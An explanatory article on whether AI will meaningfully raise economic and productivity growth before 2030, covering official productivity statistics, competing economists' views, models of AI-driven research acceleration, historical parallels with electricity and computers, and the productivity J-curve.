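# Near-term economic growth from AI, and what the record of data-driven forecasting says about predicting it

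## What growth, productivity and prediction mean here

Economic growth is the rise in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Over long periods it comes largely from better ways of producing them. Some of these came from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Economists debate whether artificial intelligence (AI) is one. The current wave of AI began in late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and performs tasks in ordinary language. By 2026 businesses were paying for such systems to write software, draft documents and deal with customers, and technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the data centres that run them.

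People disagree about whether this will meaningfully raise sales, profits and output in the near term, from now to about 2030. Some think AI is already raising growth and that the official statistics have begun to show it. Others expect large gains, but only after firms have spent years reorganising their work around the technology. The most sceptical expect small gains before 2030, because they think AI can profitably do only a modest share of the tasks that make up an economy. The dispute also raises the more general problem of how far anyone can predict such things from past data, with which forecasters and computer scientists have decades of experience.

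### Output per hour

An economy can produce more if people work more hours or produce more per hour. Output per hour is called labour productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the official American figures, defines it in the *Office of Productivity and Technology* chapter of its methods handbook as real output (output adjusted for inflation) divided by hours worked.

Output rose 2.6% and hours worked rose 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Labour productivity, or output per hour, therefore rose 2.4% (1.026 / 1.002 = 1.024). Subtraction gives the same answer when changes are this small. Nearly all of the year's growth came from higher productivity.

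These figures cover the "nonfarm business sector", which excludes government, private households and nonprofits that serve households. BLS leaves these out because statisticians estimate their output mainly from what the workers earn, so measured output per hour hardly changes even when people get more done. If AI makes a tax office or a charity hospital more efficient, most of the gain will not appear in these figures.

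### Splitting productivity growth into its parts

If a translation agency produces more pages per hour of work, it may have bought its translators faster computers. This is capital deepening, an increase in capital per hour worked. It may have hired more experienced people, which BLS records as a change in labour composition. Or it may have found a better way to divide up the texts, so that the same people produce more with the same machines. This last gain is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain.

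The method for separating these goes back to the economist Robert Solow, who in 1957 wrote output as

Q = A × f(K, L)

where Q is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the state of technology. Solow's method assumes competitive markets, and it assumes that doubling both inputs doubles output. The growth of A is then the growth of output minus the growth of the two inputs, with each input weighted by its share of costs. Labour input itself grows in two ways, through more hours (H) and through a more skilled workforce (labour composition, LC). Subtracting the growth of hours from output growth and rearranging gives the growth-accounting identity:

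growth of Q/H ≈ growth of A + s × growth of K/H + (1 − s) × growth of LC

Here s is capital's share of costs. Labour productivity growth is the sum of TFP growth, growth in capital per hour weighted by capital's share, and growth in labour composition weighted by labour's share.

BLS calculates TFP once a year, so the most recent full breakdown of labour productivity growth is for 2025. In BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), capital per hour grew 2.3% that year and labour composition 0.6%. The published figures imply a capital share of about 0.4, so capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points and labour composition 0.4. TFP contributed 0.8. These add up to 2.1 rather than the published 2.2 because of rounding.

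The split matters for AI because a data centre is capital. Building thousands of them raises capital per hour worked, and with it labour productivity, even if nobody outside the technology industry works any better. A rise in TFP would be better evidence that AI makes work more efficient, but it would not be proof, because TFP includes everything the measured inputs don't explain, such as better management and economies of scale. TFP also rises in a boom because staff and machines are busier, so some economists prefer utilisation-adjusted TFP, which corrects for this. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that statisticians may credit some of a real gain from AI to capital deepening when it belongs to TFP, or the reverse.

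### How much growth would be meaningful

An extra percentage point of annual productivity growth compounds over time. Over ten years, output per hour rises by about 16% at 1.5% annual growth and by about 28% at 2.5%. Both rates are realistic for the United States, as the BLS record shows.

| Yearly growth in output per hour | Where the rate comes from | Gain after 4 years | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
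| 1.5% | Average, end of 2007 to end of 2019 | 6% | 16% |
| 2.2% | Average since early 1947 | 9% | 24% |
| 2.3% | Average since the end of 2019 | 10% | 26% |
| 2.5% | One point above the 2007–19 average | 10% | 28% |

An extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would clearly be meaningful. After a decade, each hour of work would yield about 10% more than it otherwise would have, and even by 2030 the gap would be about 4%. An extra tenth of a point a year would add only about 1% after ten years, and nobody could confidently detect it in the published numbers, because revisions can be larger than that. The estimate for the latest year was 2.1% in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* and was later revised to 2.4%. Whether an effect between those two sizes is meaningful is a judgement call.

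The yardstick applies to the growth AI adds, not to total growth, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Growth of 2.4% is almost a full point higher than in the sluggish years from 2007 to 2019, but ordinary compared with the average since 1947. About three of the seven years behind the 2.3% average came before ChatGPT, so the current kind of AI cannot explain all of the improvement.

### Sales, data centres and the productivity of users

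People who argue about AI and growth often conflate AI companies' sales, spending on data centres, and the productivity of the people and firms that use AI. These are counted differently in economic statistics, and any of them can rise without the others.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic at $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Both figures are run rates, which extend recent revenue to a full year, and outsiders have sometimes got them badly wrong. In October, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, about $20 billion below earlier reports (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

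Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, is the sum of the value added by each business, which is what the business produces minus what it buys from other businesses to produce it. Even an accurate sales figure therefore doesn't measure economic growth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, illustrates this with an AI software company (BEA, 2026). The company has capital (servers) and labour (developers), but it also buys energy, materials such as semiconductors, and services such as cloud computing. Its value added is what remains after subtracting those purchases.

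When a household pays for a chatbot, the payment counts as consumption and adds to GDP. When an insurer pays $1 million for AI subscriptions, an AI company's sales rise by $1 million, but the insurer's value added falls by the same amount, so GDP does not change unless the insurer produces more or saves on other purchases. If the subscriptions let the insurer handle the same claims in fewer hours, productivity rises because total output stays the same while hours fall.

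Nobody knows how AI sales divide between these cases. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found no data on the split and assumed that a large share goes to final users. They reasoned that other industries had only begun to adopt AI. The assumption was reasonable in January 2026, but it gets weaker as more firms adopt AI.

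Spending on data centres is larger. Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expected to put more than $720 billion into capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Statisticians count such spending in the United States as investment, so it adds to GDP immediately, even if the buildings never earn back their cost. But they then subtract imports, because GDP covers only domestic production, and much of the equipment comes from abroad. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports estimates by Federal Reserve economists that AI-related investment contributed about 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025 before imports were subtracted, and only 0.14 after. In the first quarter of 2026, it contributed 0.73 points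 after imports, out of total growth of 2.1%.

Investment adds to growth only when it rises from one year to the next. If companies spent $720 billion again the next year and the year after, that spending would contribute roughly zero to growth in those years.

How AI affects its users' productivity is therefore the most important question for lasting growth, and the hardest to answer. Carpinelli and colleagues expect AI to appear in the national accounts first as spending, with productivity gains following more slowly as organisations redesign their work. In July 2026 Soto and colleagues judged that the American evidence still fitted a phase of building rather than broad change in how people work.

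### How a model learns from past data

Growth forecasts and AI systems both use models that learn from records. A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers. A bakery deciding how many loaves to bake, for example, might use a model trained on the weekday, the weather and the number of loaves sold for each day of the past three years. These recorded examples are the model's training data. A computer applies the formula to each day, compares the result with actual sales and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, are first trained in much the same way, but they have billions of adjustable numbers and learn from text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Their developers then train them further by other methods.

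A good fit to the records is weak evidence that the model will predict well. With enough adjustable numbers, a formula can reproduce every accident in the data, such as a school party's one-off purchase of two hundred rolls, and still be useless for predicting next week's sales. Developers therefore hold back part of the records, train the model on the rest and measure its errors on the part they held back. For a forecast, the held-out records should be the most recent ones. If the bakery held back random days instead, the model could estimate each missing day from the days on either side, which is much easier than predicting the future. The test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who tries fifty models and keeps the one with the best held-out score has partly fitted the model to the test.

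Held-out testing works as long as the future resembles the records. If the office block opposite the bakery closes, the bakery's customers change, and a model trained on the old sales makes bad forecasts even though it passed a fair test. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. It can affect language models too. Soto and colleagues note that high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, do not always carry over to the tasks people do at work.

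Feedback is harder to notice. It occurs when a model's outputs change the data it is later trained on or the outcomes it is later tested against. Suppose the model predicts 80 sales on a day when 120 people will want bread. The bakery bakes 80 loaves, sells out by noon and records 80 sales, so the forecast looks perfect. The next version of the model trains on that record and learns that demand is low. A held-out test will not catch the mistake, because the sales records for the held-out days also omit customers who came after the bread sold out.

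### Where the two subjects meet

The commercial value of AI depends on how reliable its outputs are. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, produces a widely used measure of AI progress. It times how long human experts need to complete tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half of the time. That length has grown very quickly, but an employer can rarely give an AI model tasks that it fails half of the time without paying somebody to check the results.

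The problem gets worse when tasks depend on one another. An AI system that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will complete a ten-step job correctly about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%. Soto and colleagues point out that replacing a complete workflow, rather than helping with an isolated task, requires reliable and often costly integration with a firm's own systems. Forecasting AI's effect on growth therefore partly means forecasting how reliable it will be in conditions that developers' tests may not cover.

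Forecasts of growth can also affect growth itself, because investors, managers and governments act on them. If they believe that AI will bring a boom, share prices rise, companies find it easier to raise money for data centres, and the construction adds to GDP within months. Gloomy forecasts can have the opposite effect, and Soto and colleagues list a lower expected return among the possible reasons for a future slowdown in investment. Computer scientists call this effect of a forecast on its own outcome performative prediction. A forecast of strong growth from AI could come true for a year or two through investment alone, before the technology had made anyone outside the industry more productive.

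## The view that AI is already raising growth

Economists who hold this view point to output per hour rather than the construction of data centres. Output per hour in the United States has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which keeps revising its estimates. These economists infer that AI caused part of the acceleration, mostly from its timing and from studies of individual firms. Their projections for the next few years are based less on the national accounts than on what AI models can already do.

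### Brynjolfsson and the 2025 figures

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford University, made the best-known version of the case in the Financial Times in February 2026. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its count of the jobs American employers added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. In 2024 they had added 1.46 million. Output, meanwhile, seemed to be growing well, and running estimates put fourth-quarter GDP growth at an annual rate of 3.7%. If output rises and the number of workers hardly changes, each worker must be producing more. Brynjolfsson put US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it's slightly terrifying* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes him calling this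 decoupling of output from labour "the hallmark of productivity growth".

Brynjolfsson has long argued that firms adopting a general-purpose technology first spend years on training and reorganisation that yield little measurable output (the productivity J-curve). He read the 2025 figures as a sign that American firms were moving from this investment phase to a "harvest phase", in which the earlier work raises measurable output.

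The revision explains only a small part of the 2.7%. The United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so removing 403,000 lowers the count by about a quarter of one percent and can raise measured productivity growth by at most about a quarter of a point. Job growth was already very slow before the revision. Most of the result therefore depends on the output figure, and the 3.7% was an estimate made before the official number came out. In March The Economist, in an article reprinted as The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, cited an estimate of only about 1.9% for 2025. BLS later published 2.2%. According to the same article, output and employment growth have differed by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950, so a gap of this kind can easily occur without a new technology.

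Brynjolfsson was more careful than his headline, saying that no one could confirm a trend until several more periods of sustained growth had followed. He also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*).

Brynjolfsson bet the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth would average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Andrew McAfee, who co-founded Workhelix with Brynjolfsson, describes the bet in geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Gordon thought this unlikely after a decade in which, by his count, growth had averaged 1.1%. It has averaged 2.3% since the end of 2019, so Brynjolfsson will probably win unless it drops below about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade. But the bet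 is on total productivity growth, so he could win even if AI contributed little.

Daniel Rock, a third Workhelix founder, told McAfee that today's statistics probably reflect the machine learning of the 2010s, the kind of system that ranks search results or predicts demand. Rock thinks generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is still too new to show up in them. This partly answers the objection that productivity picked up before ChatGPT. But if he is right, the 2025 figures are also weak evidence about the effects of generative AI, on which companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

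### Furman's change of mind

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, had doubted that AI was visible in the national data. On 5 March 2026, after BLS revised productivity upwards, he said he now agreed with Brynjolfsson. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas summarises Furman's reasoning and reports a similar change of view.

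Furman measured productivity growth in a way that adjusts for the business cycle. Growth over a year or two can be misleading because firms coming out of a recession can raise output quickly by using idle staff and machines. Economists therefore often calculate compound annual growth in output per hour from one peak of the cycle to the next, when firms are using their capacity about equally hard. For the current cycle, Furman calculated growth of 2.2% a year from the last quarter of 2019 to the last quarter of 2025, compared with about 1.5% in the previous cycle, from 2007 to 2019. He ranked the current cycle second-best since 1973, behind the dotcom era, but only average for the whole period since the Second World War.

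The recent end of the comparison is uncertain because nobody knows yet whether late 2025 was a peak. Furman also made a comparison that avoids this problem, using the productivity path that the Congressional Budget Office projected in January 2020. The office, which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, made that projection without knowing about the pandemic or ChatGPT. By the end of 2025, output per hour was 2.2% above the projected path, which is nearly 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year over six years.

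The two calculations show that productivity has grown faster than people expected and that the business cycle is unlikely to be the whole reason, but neither contains any information about AI. To connect the growth to AI, Furman cited the growing number of studies that find gains inside particular businesses. Ma quotes Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who drew a similar inference from the third quarter of 2025, when output in information and communication technology rose while employment there fell. Other economists interpret the same aggregate figures differently. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, attributes the surge to heavier use of existing capital, though he told Axios that AI is "part of the story". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026) think the pickup probably reflects factors older than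 generative AI.

By July, Furman had estimated that productivity had grown 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 and that AI had contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total. He gave these figures in an interview reported in Chinese in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Has AI really raised productivity?; Feng, 2026), and added that AI need not be the main cause of the improvement. At 2.1% a year, output per hour rises by about 14% in six and a half years, so by his estimate AI accounts for about one twenty-eighth of the rise. Even if all of AI's contribution came after ChatGPT's release, it would be around 0.14 points a year.

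Furman's favoured prediction was that productivity growth would rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, which he contrasted with the 10% a year that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. That extra percentage point is about seven times what AI has added in a typical year since ChatGPT, on the generous reading. Part of the increase has already happened, because growth has been running above 2%, but by his own account AI need not be the main reason. Extrapolating AI's measured effect would not produce his forecast, so it needs a separate argument that the effect will grow.

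In November, Furman (2026) separated the effects of spending and productivity more sharply in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He ran the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy with and without the extra data-centre investment since mid-2024. That investment had reached 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend by the third quarter of 2026. It raised GDP by only about 0.3% in the simulation, because he assumed that companies import three-quarters of what they buy, and because the model's central bank raises interest rates when demand is high. Adding the accompanying boom in share prices raised the effect to 0.6%. He left any productivity gains out of the simulation. He believes they have begun, but wrote that one has to "squint" to see the signs, which are "debatable and not large".

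This result weakens a common objection to Brynjolfsson's argument, which is that data-centre construction, rather than more productive work, kept output growing in 2025. If construction has raised GDP by only 0.3% over more than two years, it cannot explain much of that growth. Furman warns, however, that the estimate comes from one model and is not definitive.

### The argument from unused capability

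The case for larger gains soon starts from the gap between what AI models can do and what firms use them for. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. According to Imas, Brynjolfsson says businesses typically use AI for narrow tasks such as translating or summarising a text. He contrasts this with a small group of "power users" who finish in hours what used to take weeks by handing whole workflows to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

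In the July interview Furman sorted firms in much the same way. Some have become less productive for now because they hired people to work out how to use AI but have not increased their output. Most have not adopted it at scale. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot. In an average across all firms, the first group's losses offset some of the successful firms' gains. Furman expects the first group to learn to use AI well and the firms that have not adopted it to start. Even if AI models never improved again, he said, large gains would remain, because firms use only a small part of what today's models can do.

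A hypothetical example shows how this could add a point to annual growth. Suppose the successful firms account for 10% of all hours worked and AI has raised their output per hour by 10%. This raises national output per hour by about 1%. If firms with another 40% of hours get the same gain over the next four years, the national figure rises by a further 4%, or about a point a year, without any new invention. The weak assumption is that later firms will gain as much as the early ones. Firms that succeed first probably have work that suits AI unusually well. But later firms can copy methods that others have tested, and they will start with better models.

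Furman's most concrete example is the Council, his former workplace. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of 35 did when he ran it, which would more than triple output per person. This is a thought experiment, and Furman says his first public remarks on the subject drew a generally negative reaction, including from former colleagues. He also distinguishes reproducing the Council's past work from deciding what it should do next. The main productivity figures don't cover the Council because it is a government office.

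According to the Canadian bank BMO, Anthropic researchers estimated in November 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth as use spread. Early in 2026 they lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. BMO notes that Anthropic sells AI models and benefits from high estimates, but even the lower range would be a large change. All of these figures depend on adoption, so they are little help in predicting how much of the gain will happen by 2030.

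Many economists expect AI's capabilities to keep growing. In July 2026 Brynjolfsson helped organise a statement which opens with the possibility that AI becomes "radically more powerful over the next 10 years". Axios counted 16 Nobel laureates among the first 200 or so signatories, and Furman also signed.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A stronger version of the view holds that AI will make AI improve faster. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the mechanism. Better AI systems do more of the work of AI researchers, which in effect enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems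 that enlarge it again.

A feedback loop of this kind does not necessarily lead to self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates three cases that people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever today's output is an input to tomorrow's, and most technologies have one. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without more researchers or chips from outside the loop. In an intelligence explosion, the equations have capabilities reaching infinity in finite time, which cannot literally happen. AI companies' reports that their models speed up internal research are evidence of a feedback loop, but they do not show that it is strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining.

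Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out how strong it would have to be. A version with only one research sector, simpler than theirs, shows the logic. Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research effort:

growth rate of A = R / A^β

The number β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology doubles the research effort needed to keep it growing at the same rate. As long as people do the research, R depends mainly on the number of researchers, and growth cannot accelerate for long.

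Automation lets technology raise R. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology increases research effort by t% because the AI researchers are better or cheaper to run. Suppose it adds another e% because a richer economy can pay for more computing. Growth then accelerates if

t + e > β

Suppose β = 1.5 and t = 1. When technology doubles, better AI doubles research effort, but maintaining the growth rate requires 2.8 times as much effort, so growth slows. If e is 0.7, research effort increases to 3.2 times its earlier level and growth speeds up. In the general form of this condition, stated by Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Their model has several research sectors, and progress in one can help the others, so a loop too weak to sustain itself in software alone may still lead to explosive growth. In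 a simulation they fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years.

Bottlenecks are the main reason to doubt this. If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. For it to go a hundred times as fast, AI would have to do 99% of the work. This is why Davidson and colleagues find in their model that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. Whether they will be is an empirical question. Computing power and data can also run short. Higher output can pay for more of both, but chip factories take years to build.

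*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a different objection, that standard models treat researchers as interchangeable. In those models, enough first-year computer science students would eventually outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead separates efficiency, which is how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Efficiency gains, like population growth, supply more researchers of the same quality, which may not help with tasks that need a better one.

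Estimates of β and the strength of the loops are still rough. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for a loop through better chip designs, and 80% for one through making more chips. These figures are the researchers' judgements. The paper draws on then-unpublished mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the four economists behind the model. The chip-production loop, which the researchers consider most likely to work, also depends on the slowest construction. If the six years in the simulation start only once software research is fully automated, much of the effect on growth would come after 2030.

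## The view that the gains will come after a delay

Someone can believe that AI will matter as much as electricity and still expect little extra growth before 2030. Electric motors and computers both took decades to raise national productivity noticeably, because firms had to change much else before the new machines made them more productive. Brynjolfsson gave this explanation for the weak productivity figures of the 2010s, years before he announced a harvest phase.

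### How electricity reached the factory

Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan developed the light bulb in 1879, and by 1881 generating stations were running in New York and London. Yet in 1900 only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. The economic historian Paul David described this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which Pethokoukis (2023) quotes at length in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. David pointed out that the light bulb was about as old in 1900 as the first microprocessors were when he wrote.

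Steam engines still supplied around 80% of factory power at that time, according to Devine (1983). A single large engine turned shafts and belts that ran through the whole building, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it. When they first bought electric motors, they often kept the shafts and belts and replaced only the engine. This saved some energy but didn't change how the work was done.

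The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Factories could then spread over a single floor, with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them, and a manager could rearrange one department without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap a steam-era factory that still worked. Architects and engineers also had to work out the details separately for many industries.

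David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, show that the gains arrived abruptly. After growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades, TFP in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which points to a common cause. Changes in the labor market also contributed. Mass immigration from Europe ended after 1914, real industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% within a decade, and employers became choosier about whom they hired. The forty-year delay therefore depended partly on when other conditions were met, which makes it a poor basis for predicting when AI's effects will arrive.

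### Computers and the boom of 1995 to 2004

Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (source identified in Stand-Up Economist, *Solow's computer age quote*). *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews one common explanation for this, that computers made up only a small share of the country's capital. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) notes that computers levelled off at about 5% of business equipment only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit.

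Firms that had computers also needed time to benefit from them. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found in earlier research that the productivity gains from a firm's computer spending peaked after about seven years. Companies installing large planning systems typically spent several times as much on training and redesigning their procedures as on the hardware and software.

The acceleration came eight years after Solow's remark. From 1995 to 2004, American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year. Growth then slowed to 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, and it slowed in nearly every other rich country too. Although the boom ended, ten years at the higher rate left output per hour about 16% higher than it would have been at the lower rate.

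Economists disagree about what the end of the boom means. Robert Gordon regards the boom as a one-off. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors point out that productivity growth also slowed between 1924 and 1932, midway through the era of electricity and the combustion engine, before recovering to 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. They infer that a general-purpose technology can raise productivity in several waves. That is possible, but a theory that allows for several waves is consistent with almost any sequence of good and bad decades.

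Forecasts drawn from these parallels have a poor record. In 1999 David and Wright saw signs of a coming phase of faster TFP growth, and a few years later Jovanovic and Rousseau predicted that growth in the first half of the twenty-first century would exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s. The slowdown began soon afterwards. The parallels also include only technologies that succeeded. Technologies that never have much economic effect start slowly too, so we cannot tell from a slow start which kind AI is.

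### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also distort the statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that firms adopting a new technology build intangible assets, such as trained staff, new procedures and usable data. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but mostly do not count the assets as output, so measured productivity falls below true productivity. Later the assets help the firm produce more, but they aren't recorded as inputs either. The extra output then looks like a gain in efficiency, and measured TFP growth is too high.

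An invented example shows both errors. An insurance-claims company employs 100 people, who each produce $100,000 of output a year. In year 2 it moves ten of them from claims to reorganising the company around AI, and nothing else changes. Their new work is worth as much as the claims output the company loses, and each dollar's worth of that work adds 40 cents a year to output from the following year on.

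| Year | Staff reorganising | Counted output ($m) | Uncounted investment ($m) | Measured growth per worker | Growth with the investment counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 | −10.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 10 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 9.6% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 11.0 | 0 | 6.8% | 1.9% |

If the new procedures count as output, the company's output per worker never fell, and it rose steadily from year 3. The company seems to have a slump and then a boom because the accounts leave out its investment in those procedures. The workers are 10% more productive by year 5, but growth accounting would attribute the whole gain to TFP, although all of it is the return on that investment.

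For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors express the error roughly as

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = a × growth of U − b × growth of I

Here U is the stock of uncounted assets and I is the year's uncounted investment in them. The weight a is the return on those assets as a share of output, and b is the value of the uncounted investment as a share of output. Early on, investment grows faster than the stock, so the error is negative. Later the investment levels off or falls while the stock is still growing, and the error turns positive. A graph of the error over time therefore dips and then climbs, like a J. In year 5 of the example, the growing stock adds 1.9 percentage points and the end of the investment adds 4.9, which together make up the entire measured rise of 6.8%.

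The growth rate of uncounted investment therefore matters more than its size. In slides with the same title as the paper, *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) gives research and development as an example. Each dollar invested in it seems to come with about a dollar of hidden assets, but firms have invested in research at a stable rate for decades, so the two errors nearly cancel.

Hidden assets are hard to measure directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer them from share prices, reasoning that investors pay for trained staff and good procedures even when accountants ignore them. Earlier work found that each dollar of computer equipment and software was associated with about $12 of market value, give or take $4. Using a multiple of about ten, they estimate that true TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The method requires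 investors to be right on average. If they overprice technology companies, or if a company is valuable because it has little competition, the calculation wrongly counts the extra value as hidden investment.

Even if the estimates are correct, the J-curve cannot explain the slowdown after 2004. The gap between true and official productivity widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017, more slowly than during the boom, so Syverson concludes that the true slowdown was larger than the official one. The claim that firms take time to reorganise is separate from the claim that productivity is mismeasured while they do. The history of computers supports the claim of a delay better than it supports blaming weak figures on mismeasurement.

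### Bottlenecks

Reorganisation is slow partly because a new technology improves some steps of a job and leaves others unchanged. The economist Charles Jones calls the steps that hold back the rest weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI automates tasks in both research and the production of goods. Growth still picks up slowly in the model because the remaining tasks depend on people, whose productivity improves slowly. Doing more of the automated tasks is a poor substitute for doing the remaining ones.

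Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes half of the work ten times faster. That half now takes 30 minutes and the rest still takes five hours, so the job takes 5.5 hours and output per hour rises by 82%. If AI then becomes another ten times faster, the job takes five hours and three minutes, a further gain of only 9%. Even infinitely fast AI could no more than double the original output. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of k, then

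overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

The same thing can happen between industries. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a hypothetical economy that produces only articles and buildings. AI that writes a hundred times faster might only double the size of this economy, because people still need buildings and can't use articles instead. Similarly, televisions became cheap as factories improved, while health care and education took a growing share of spending.

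Bottlenecks are a better argument against explosive growth than against meaningful growth. A gain of 82% spread over twenty years would be 3% a year, far above the threshold of one extra percentage point. The near-term effect of bottlenecks depends on which steps remain. If the other five hours are spent typing up notes, the next AI model may be able to do that work, but it is less likely to shorten the wait for a building permit or a patient's recovery.

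### Where mistakes are expensive

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and treats improving AI methods, building applications, and getting them adopted as separate stages. The legal scholarship journal Jotwell gives an example from law, in which a developer trains a better language model, somebody turns it into a legal research tool, and law firms then have to be persuaded to use it. Each stage moves at its own pace, and faster progress in methods does little to speed up adoption.

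Adoption is slowest where errors do serious harm. *Prospect* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's work on hospital systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that often fail in real use. A hospital cannot test such a system by trial and error without endangering patients. Self-driving cars took far longer than their developers expected because unusual situations kept arising on the road. Other delays have little to do with accuracy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious, because many organisations would have to act together to modernise it.

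They say their argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down. In their view, the main barriers lie outside the AI system, so a better model cannot remove them. This is persuasive for hospitals and aviation, but less so for writing software or marketing copy, where a user can often spot a bad result and easily discard it. Using AI for that kind of work could add to growth well before AI flies planes. Better models can also remove some of the barriers, since a system that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking.

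### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

A factory owner in 1910 had to buy motors and eventually a new building, whereas an office worker can open an AI program on a computer already on the desk. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson acknowledge this difference themselves. Once one machine has learned a skill, its developer can copy it to others over a network almost at once, while every new factory architect had to learn the trade. AI can also aid its own adoption by writing the code that connects it to a company's databases, documenting old procedures and teaching the staff. This would make the uncounted investment cheaper and the dip in the J-curve shorter.

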